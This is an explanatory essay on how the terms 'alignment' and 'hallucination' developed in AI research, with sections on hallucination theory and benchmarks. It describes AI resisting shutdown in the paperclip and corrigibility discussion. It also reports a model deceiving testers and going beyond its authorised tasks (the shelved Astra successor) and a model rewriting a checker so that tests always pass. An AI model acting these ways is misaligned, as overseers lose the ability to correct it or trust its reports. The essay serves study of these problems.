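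"Alignment" was already a popular word when AI researchers adopted it. In *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman compared how many hits a search of scholarly works returned for "alignment" and for the common word "results". "Results" had about 10.5 times as many hits as "alignment" in 1970–1974, but only 0.6 times as many in 2010–2014 and 1.9 times as many in 2020–2024. The relative use of "alignment" peaked before AI researchers adopted the word, so they cannot have caused its rise. They chose a word that other academics, and managers, already used for getting things to point the same way. Liberman also suspects some influence from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a character's "alignment" is its moral outlook.

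### The paperclip maximiser

In Bostrom's thought experiment, as Burden retells it, a superintelligent system is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It calculates that it can make more by turning the Earth, including the people on it, into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected this and related ideas, and press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk brought them a wider audience. The example probably spread easily outside the field because it is a story that needs no mathematics and resembles the tales Wiener had used.

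Bostrom argues that telling the system to make one million paperclips and then shut down would not solve the problem, because it can never be completely certain how many it has made. Suppose one count leaves a 1% chance of error, and each recount divides the remaining chance by ten. After five counts, the chance of error is one in a million, which is still above zero. If the system's only aim is to maximise the probability that the million paperclips exist, it always has a reason to count again and to add more machines to do the counting.

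Giving the system a reason to accept being switched off is also difficult. Soares and colleagues examined how much value a designer should assign to shutdown. If the value is too low, the system resists, and if it is too high, the system does something alarming so that people switch it off. If the designer makes the system indifferent between shutdown and carrying on, it may take large risks and then force a shutdown unless the result is excellent.

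These examples rest on two general claims. The first is that systems with very different goals have the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro developed this idea before Bostrom, who calls it instrumental convergence. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It is a reply to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise that making paperclips isn't worth destroying the world.

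The thought experiment shows that a disaster requires neither malice nor faulty reasoning. But it depends on strong assumptions: the system maximises one quantity without limit, that quantity leaves out nearly everything people value, and nobody can stop the system. It includes no estimate of how likely developers are to build such a system. Burden points out that people do not obviously behave as if they were maximising a single quantity, so human-level intelligence does not require doing so. It is an open question whether superintelligence would.

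The paperclip story can also mislead readers about the problem with today's models. A current language model can explain why nobody who asks for paperclips wants the Earth destroyed, whereas the story suggests a machine too literal-minded to grasp what people meant. The harder question is whether a model acts on what it understands. UK AISI's July 2026 incident, in which a model took actions that it would itself describe as harmful, is closer to that problem than the paperclip factory. Developers also do not write a goal such as "maximise paperclips" into a language model.

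### From preventing catastrophe to following instructions

Until about 2020, most AI researchers either ignored the alignment problem or thought it silly to speak of a program's intentions. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the researcher David Krueger says GPT-3 changed this. Users had to coax the model into being useful, but alignment techniques made its successors follow instructions. Krueger writes that alignment, which others had dismissed as nonsense, became central to the industry almost overnight.

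The meaning of "alignment" changed along with its status. Many researchers now used the term for getting language models to do what their users want, which includes making them more competent. The original question, whether a powerful system can be trusted not to act against people, became one topic among several. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "AI alignment" as more specific to existential risk than "AI safety", but more recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff."

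Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, distinguish four senses of alignment that now exist side by side in work on language models:

1. A technical sense from the modelling of sequences. In machine translation, for instance, alignment means matching the words of a sentence with their counterparts in another language.
2. An evaluative sense, in which people judge whether the output of a pretrained model is acceptable.
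3. A corrective sense, in which developers use further training to introduce values from outside and suppress unwanted behaviour.
4. The sense in debates about existential risk, where the survival of humanity may depend on alignment.

They describe alignment as a bridge between two kinds of norm. A pretrained model reproduces what is statistically normal in its training text, and developers push it towards what they think it ought to produce. If insults are common in the text, for example, the model will tend to produce them until someone trains it not to. This account fits the second and third senses well. It also shows why success in the third sense is weak evidence about the fourth, because stopping a chatbot from insulting people does not show what a much more capable system would do with access to a power grid.

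The meaning of "safety" has broadened in a similar way. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows the idea of concept creep from psychology, where it describes how words for harm gradually cover more. The paper takes its starting definition of safety from safety science, which studies how to prevent accidents. In AI, the word has spread beyond that definition horizontally, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically, to milder harms such as effects on mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and drawbacks in the change, and do not say whether it is progress.

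Some of the broadening of these terms was deliberate. Krueger recalls that around 2015 people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" partly because it also covered respectable topics such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to restore the focus on extinction.

"Alignment" has also come to cover less severe problems, from extinction down to poor workmanship. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* counts sloppy work and overselling as forms of misalignment. Overselling is easier to defend as an example, because a model that exaggerates what it has achieved is misleading its user, and a more capable model could do so about something important. Sloppiness could be misalignment if the model is able to do careful work and doesn't, or it could be a lack of skill. Misalignment looks common and relatively mild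 if the definition includes both, but rare and speculative if it covers only catastrophe.

### Two complaints about the word

Krueger calls "alignment" a dangerous word because the confusions it causes all make the situation look better than it is. One is the assumption that solving the technical problem would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even a perfectly aligned system has to be aligned with someone. The word refers to whether an AI obeys, but its pleasant sound suggests that the question of whom it should obey is also settled. Krueger and his co-authors have argued that AI systems may come to serve institutions such as companies, which pursue profit and have no fundamental concern for people. A small group could also use obedient systems to seize power.

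*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes two words to separate these questions. "Aimability" would mean getting a system to do what its owner or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Under these definitions, nearly all technical work on alignment concerns aimability. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger defends "alignment" as a good name for the technical work, though an imperfect one because Russell and Christiano used it differently. He accepts another phrase, such as "AGI existential safety", for the whole problem (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth). His position is reasonable for specialists, who can check which sense a colleague means, but it helps less when companies use the word in public.

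OpenAI's publications about GPT-6 Astra illustrate this. In September 2026 the Filipino version of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced the model as the world's most intelligent and most aligned. Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document on the model's safety, to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. The two statements are compatible, since the most aligned model may still be unreliable, but far more people read advertisements than change logs. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the limits of its evidence partly answers Krueger, while the slogan is an example of what he objects to.

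Other critics think the word draws attention to the machines and away from the people responsible for them. Schwerzmann and Campolo argue that alignment is fundamentally about control, and that treating ethics as a problem of control weakens people's ability to make political decisions about how to live with AI. If the question is how to make a hiring program follow its employer's criteria, for instance, nobody has to ask whether a program should be choosing employees at all. One reader commented under Liberman's post that the "human deployers of the systems" are the ones who need alignment. Another complained that a conference's list of alignment topics omitted plagiarism and the theft of creative work.

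The list, for a special track at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, partly answers this objection because it included governance, deliberate misuse, fair distribution of risks, and ways for affected people to help choose the values that systems follow. Some alignment failures also cause harm now. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. This happened because the company had given too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up ratings. Even if a company is held responsible for its product, its engineers still have to work out how to make the product behave.

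None of this fully answers Schwerzmann and Campolo's objection, because a committee can add governance to a list of alignment topics and still treat governance as a way of managing machines that someone has already decided to build. Krueger would probably agree. He fears extinction and they are wary of the whole framework, but all three warn that a technical term can make a decision about power look like an engineering task.

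### A release test in September 2026

By 2026 a commercial product could also be called misaligned. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a signal that the forthcoming Astra model was misaligned, which it explained as "when AI goes against intended goals". But the finding it reported, that Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, was about capability. A model can be good at hacking and still do what its developers intend.

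The next case was more clearly about alignment. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company confirmed the decision after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

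The failure accompanied an improvement in avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model sometimes kept going by using outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. An agent that finds a database locked can report the problem or look for another way in, and training that discourages giving up may encourage the second response. Jain called the balance difficult, and OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the regression.

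The decision is evidence that alignment tests can stop a company's launch, so "alignment" is more than an advertising term. But Rai's report gives no failure rates or pass mark, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result. OpenAI tested for a form of intent alignment, checking whether the model stayed within its instructions and reported honestly to its user. That is very different from testing whether it would preserve humanity, though a superintelligent system that failed on these points would be dangerous too.

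News organisations explained alignment to their readers in different ways. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* says that an aligned model behaves in line with human goals and values, then describes training it to follow instructions, without mentioning that the two can conflict. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who defines alignment as getting AI to "try to do the right thing by human standards", and notes that researchers disagree about whether alignment is possible. Singh wrote *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned that month. She concentrates on systems more capable than their supervisors and quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment sufficiently. Her article would leave readers thinking that alignment is mainly about superintelligence,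 while the Astra stories would suggest that it is about agents exceeding their permissions.

In October the regional French site Toulouse7 published an explainer, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), which introduced alignment as a subject of recent debate and even controversy. *Disallineamento dell'AI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, explains the mechanism in more detail. It quotes Wiener's sentence from 1960 and describes a model that OpenAI was training in 2025, which had to make some software pass its tests. The model didn't fix the software but rewrote the checking function so that it always reported success. The article uses the case to distinguish misalignment from hallucination, since the model had not mistaken a false statement for a true one, and more reliable sources would not have changed what it was trying to do.

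## Why language models hallucinate, and how it is measured

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several kinds of error. As Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, it first meant output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing something the original did not. Chatbots often have no source document, and many researchers began to use the word for false statements about the world. The strictest definition counts a false statement only if the model presents it as certain.

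Suppose a newspaper article reports 12 injuries from a crash that injured 15 people. A summary that repeats the 12 is faithful to the article but false. If the summary instead gives the correct number, it is a hallucination under the oldest definition because the article does not support it. "Perhaps 20, but I'm not sure" is also false, but the strictest definition excludes it because it includes a warning that the number may be wrong. Surveys also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source or the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which add something that the source does not contain.

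Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the first authors, and 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

The confusion affects results. Kim and colleagues tested seven detection methods that look for signs of uncertainty. On average, they gave the highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model openly expressed doubt. A method can therefore seem good at detecting hallucinations because it picks out answers that already carry a warning.

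### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues also propose dividing confident errors according to whether the model can give the right answer when someone asks differently. They put factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got one wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for how the software draws words, without adding any hints. They then labelled the error:

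- If any version of the question produced the right answer, the error was a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question in psychology: people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.
- If every version produced a confident wrong answer, it was a confabulation, which suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot reach it.
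- If no version produced the right answer but the model expressed doubt in at least one, it was expressed uncertainty, which the researchers do not count as hallucination.

With instructions to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The labels became stable after about ten paraphrases. They also helped predict which remedies would work. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%.

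The test can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten independent tries. Answers to paraphrases of one question are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but some of the semantic illusions probably reflect lucky guesses. The researchers treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit because trying more versions of a question can only move errors out of that category.

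Their vocabulary is not standard either. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that change arbitrarily between tries. Kim and colleagues would label such an error a semantic illusion if one of the changing answers happened to be right.

### How pretraining produces false statements

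The most influential explanation of where hallucinations come from is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

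Their argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. In a hypothetical test, half of the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The model labels an item valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.

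Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on this test must also produce errors when it writes:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model produces is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of items that the model labels wrongly in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?").
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
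- δ (delta) measures one kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the difference between how often such texts appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the source of the training text.

Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday. Of the 365 possible answers, one is valid and 364 are errors, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so every date falls just below it and the model labels them all invalid. This is right for the errors but wrong for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. By the formula, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

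Now suppose that "I don't know" also counts as valid and that the model always gives this answer, so it never makes an error. δ is now 1, because the model always gives an answer that the source of its training text never gives for this person. The right-hand side of the formula falls just below zero, so the formula no longer requires any errors.

Pretraining rewards matching the training text, so it does not normally produce such a model. If the texts above the threshold made up 60% of a model's output but only 50% of the training text, reducing their probabilities a little would lower the penalty. Training makes these adjustments until δ is small. Measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

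Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would hallucinate even if its training text contained no errors, and they expect real models to do worse because real text does contain them. The risk of error depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a model can learn a person's birthday only by having seen it.

Another result estimates how many such facts a model will get wrong, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 fish in a catch are the only ones of their species in the catch, the next fish has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many more facts never appeared. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should give a false date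 for at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The exact formula subtracts correction terms, which for birthdays come to δ plus about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, or δ plus about one point with a billion. The result also assumes that facts are random and independent of each other, and that the questions people ask are distributed like those in the training text. It explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since most capitals appear in the text many times.

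It does not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented academic references, although most real publications are mentioned in several places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that the cause may be that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would. Poor representation also explains some counting errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because the model receives the word as a few tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

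### Why post-training can preserve guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination, and it could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention (saying "I don't know"), so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

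Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and can answer 60 correctly. It can abstain on the other 40, or guess and get 10% right. Guessing adds 4 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. The table compares the two strategies with penalties of zero, one and three points per wrong answer.

| Strategy | Correct | False | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
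| Guess on 40 | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

With no penalty, the model that produces 36 falsehoods gets the higher score, so a developer who chooses between the two versions by accuracy will choose it. With a penalty of 3, it scores far lower than a model that abstains.

The penalty also determines the confidence level above which a model should answer. If the chance of being right is *c* and an error loses *L* points, the expected score from answering is *c* − *L*(1 − *c*). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

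Real models show the same trade-off. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) included an earlier comparison, with a smaller difference in accuracy (24% against 22%) and a similar difference in errors (75% against 26%).

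Most tests reward guessing. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination test would not change much if a model that abstains still scores worse on all the others.

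They propose that tests state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. To see what difference this would make, they tried a simple method for reducing hallucination on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer interested in accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated a penalty of 1 and the scoring applied it, the method raised every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question, and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

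The experiment shows that scoring affects whether a method looks worth adopting, but it does not establish the more important claim that companies would train more reliable models if the popular tests changed. Other incentives also favor answers that sound certain, such as human raters' preference for them. The paper also acknowledges that users seldom state how confident they want a model to be, so an open rubric is less like ordinary use than the tests it would replace.

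Without the extra method, all four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. Some of the problem therefore seems to be that models are poor at judging when they are likely to be wrong.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers have concluded that language models must hallucinate. Their theorems are sound, but each applies to a system that must do something a real product could avoid.

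One line of work began with a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine what drives its result. The framework considers a model that produces statements rather than one that answers questions. It assumes that true statements are rare among all plausible ones, and that the training text doesn't indicate which unseen statements are true. Das and Srivastava show that, under these assumptions, hallucination depends on whether the model produces statements that were not in its training text, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. Without innovation it cannot, because the framework treats everything in the training text as true.

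This means that neither making a model badly calibrated nor training it on more text prevents hallucination if the model still produces new statements. Earlier work had left both possibilities open.

The assumption that the training text gives no clue about unseen statements is reasonable for birthdays, but not for most reasoning. A model that has learned to add can correctly state that 12,417 + 8,606 = 21,023, even if that sum isn't in its training text. The theorem therefore has little bearing on new statements that follow from a pattern.

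Another line of work uses the theory of computation. For certain kinds of questions, any program that must always answer yes or no will get some wrong. One example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this in every case. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers a system that may also abstain. Such a system can avoid every error by never answering, so the question is how much it can answer without error.

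Imamura shows that the limit is still there. In a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may give any response to the rest. The limit does not apply to some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Imamura notes that the theorem is about the worst case and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. It does not apply to a finite list of birthdays, which a program could look up.

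A third approach studies learning as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals its sentences one at a time, and the learner must keep producing new sentences in that language. Earlier work showed that a learner can eventually stop making errors if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be put in a numbered list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies collections too large to list. For any error rate above zero, it constructs a collection on which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. On another collection, the opponent can prevent a given learner from ever producing a correct sentence.

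These results show that an unavoidable error rate is mathematically possible, but they don't show that human languages or facts have one. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, and the results don't imply an unavoidable error rate for countable collections. The game also counts a statement as true if it belongs to the language, and the learner can't decline to answer.

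Hallucination is not inevitable in practice, mainly because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate but would not be very useful. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have to match the distribution of their training text. For a chatbot, the theorems establish a trade-off between how many questions it answers and how many it gets wrong.

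Retrieval, in which a system searches for sources before it answers, improves that trade-off. The system may find a web page with a birthday that appeared once or never in the training text, so the model can copy the date instead of remembering it. But if the search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. The source may also be wrong, or the model may misreport it, which is hallucination in its oldest sense. Searching the web also does not help a model count the letters in a word.

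### How often current models hallucinate

A model's measured hallucination rate depends on the questions and on how the testers count abstentions. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from several professional fields, uses an index that rewards correct answers and penalises false ones but not abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means the model gave as many correct answers as false ones.

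When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, and even the best models scored only slightly above 0. On a late-2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This is a large improvement in a year. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. If the index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions falsely and abstained on about 10%. The questions are deliberately hard, so errors should be less common in everyday use.

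A low hallucination rate is not enough to show that a model is reliable. On an earlier 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small cannot know many of the answers, so it probably got that rate by declining nearly every question. In April, the lowest rate on the leaderboard had been 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%.

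The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models can change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% about two hours after the announcement. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Both sets of figures show a clear improvement, but Sol hallucinated about three times as often as Astra in the first set and nearly five times as often in the second.

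Hallucination can be measured more objectively in computer code. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name from public registries. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, anyone can confirm the error by checking the registry. The error is also dangerous, because an attacker can register malicious software under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

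Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses in Python and JavaScript. In November he checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A package that someone had created after the model mentioned it still counted as invented. The rates are shares of all package mentions:

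| Model | Invented packages |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The study used the same questions as an earlier one of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the earlier study, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned, while commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The best result has not improved since then. The clearest gain is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as its commercial rivals. The older models' rates may be too high by comparison, because Churilov removed some false alarms that the earlier method probably counted. His corrections lowered his own rates by about a fifth.

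Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five models had produced. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. People had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The study does not cover the newest models, and Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, so the results cannot show whether the improvement on AA-Omniscience extends to package names.

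Hallucination rates are far higher when the question contains a false premise. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) put 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open models. Some requests, for example, named a fictional package, and others asked for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and correctly refused in 31%. They caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, so they had not simply learned to comply with anything odd, but they invented details for a correctly spelled fictional package 94% of the time.

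Larger models were much better at recognising impossible requests. On requests that broke a mathematical limit or contradicted themselves, the rate fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, compared with a fall from 88% to 61% on requests that named plausible but nonexistent software. This fits Kalai and colleagues' distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts. A model can work out that two requirements conflict, but not whether somebody has published a package with a particular name. Of the 17 models, 16 explained how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that did not exist.

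### When a hallucination is an alignment failure

Whether a hallucination is an alignment failure depends on its cause. A model that miscounts letters because it receives words as tokens lacks an ability, and one that repeats a mistake from a trusted source has bad information. Neither error is an alignment failure, because the model isn't pursuing the wrong goal.

Guessing can be a form of misalignment if the model could have recognised its uncertainty. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. If training rewards a guess more than an honest "I don't know", the reward is a bad proxy for what the developers say they want, and a model that has learned to guess because of it is misaligned in the ordinary sense of intent alignment. Kalai and colleagues make this connection when they write that "aligned models should not hallucinate".

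In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an instruction permitting the answer "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% of errors to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The models could often express doubt but had not done so by default, which suggests a problem with what training had encouraged. The result is weaker than it looks, because one doubtful answer to any version of a question was enough to change that question's label. The four larger models guessed too often when they were told the penalty, which suggests that inability also plays a part.

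A model is dishonest when it presents a claim as true although it has information that the claim is false, or presents a guess as knowledge although it has information that it is guessing. Without such information, even a confident false statement is a mistake rather than a lie, as when a person sincerely misremembers a date. Readers usually cannot tell the two apart from the output alone. When DeepSeek-V3.2 described the options of a nonexistent package, for example, it may have had no internal sign that anything was wrong.

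Some of Dasu and colleagues' results are closer to the boundary with dishonesty. About two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no caveat. In others, the model noted that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. It failed to act on its doubt, but it did warn the user. If a model expressed the same doubt in its private reasoning and left it out of its answer, the answer would be dishonest. Similarly, if a model drops one of the user's requirements and claims to have met them all, whether the claim is dishonest depends on whether the model had registered the omission.

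Kim and colleagues found that methods that read a model's internal states detected confabulations better than methods that relied on expressions of doubt in its answers. So the internal states sometimes contain signs of an error that don't appear in the answer. This is not yet evidence of dishonesty, because a signal that an outside detector can read may play no part in how the model generates its answer. To establish dishonesty, researchers would have to show that the model can use the signal, for instance to report doubt when asked, and that it still gives the confident answer.

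## How hallucination became an everyday word

When "hallucinate" entered English in the 16th century, it meant to be mistaken. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?*, a column on word origins, finds this meaning in a 1540 comic poem. For a few decades in the 17th century, the verb could also mean to deceive. The medical meaning of "hallucination", seeing or hearing something that isn't there, appears in a 1646 work by the physician Thomas Browne. Computer scientists borrowed the word with the medical meaning in mind and used it for two quite different things.

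### Two technical meanings

Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, examined the early papers and found that the term has two separate histories, one in programs that process text and one in programs that process images.

The line of work on text starts with John Tait at the University of Cambridge, who wrote a program called Scrabble that summarised short texts. Such programs relied on prewritten patterns, each describing what a text on some topic usually contains. Tait's *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers* gives the example of a man called Jack who takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" activates patterns for eating in a restaurant, shopping at a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. The restaurant pattern doesn't fit the first sentence, so Scrabble drops it. The kitchen pattern fits the shelf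 but not the basket or the payment, so Scrabble drops it after the third sentence, leaving only the shopping pattern.

An earlier program, FRUMP, could settle on a pattern that did not fit the text at all. In his 1982 dissertation, Tait called this "the hallucination of matches", because FRUMP had in effect seen the text it expected, "regardless of what the input text actually says". He objected most to the lack of any warning, and wrote that it would probably be better for the system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. This is an early version of the argument for letting chatbots answer "I don't know". The abstract of the dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, presents Scrabble as much less likely than some earlier systems to produce misleading summaries.

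In image processing, hallucination was something researchers wanted. Programs match two fingerprints by comparing the points where ridges end or split. About 12 such points are enough, but sweat pores and other noise create many false ones. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Eric Mjolsness (1986), a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, planned to remove the noise with a neural network in two stages. The network would first learn to turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage he called "hallucination". He would then modify it so that a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to the original. The method worked on one-dimensional slices of a print, but he did not achieve a satisfactory two-dimensional version.

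Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the word for enlarging small pictures of faces, such as those from surveillance cameras. Their program could turn images of 12 × 16 pixels into one of 96 × 128, with 64 times as many pixels. For each part of the face, it looked for the training photograph that matched best at low resolution and used that photograph's fine detail as a guide. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote. When they compared the results with the original photographs, their method was more accurate than a standard way of enlarging images, but it was less accurate on pictures of other subjects, mostly outdoor scenes.

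Baker and Kanade acknowledged that their program added no new information, but they expected that people asked whether they had seen the person before would be "much more confident" if they saw the enlarged picture. They counted this as an advantage, but it could also be a danger, because some of the detail that makes a witness more confident comes from other people's faces.

### From useful invention to error

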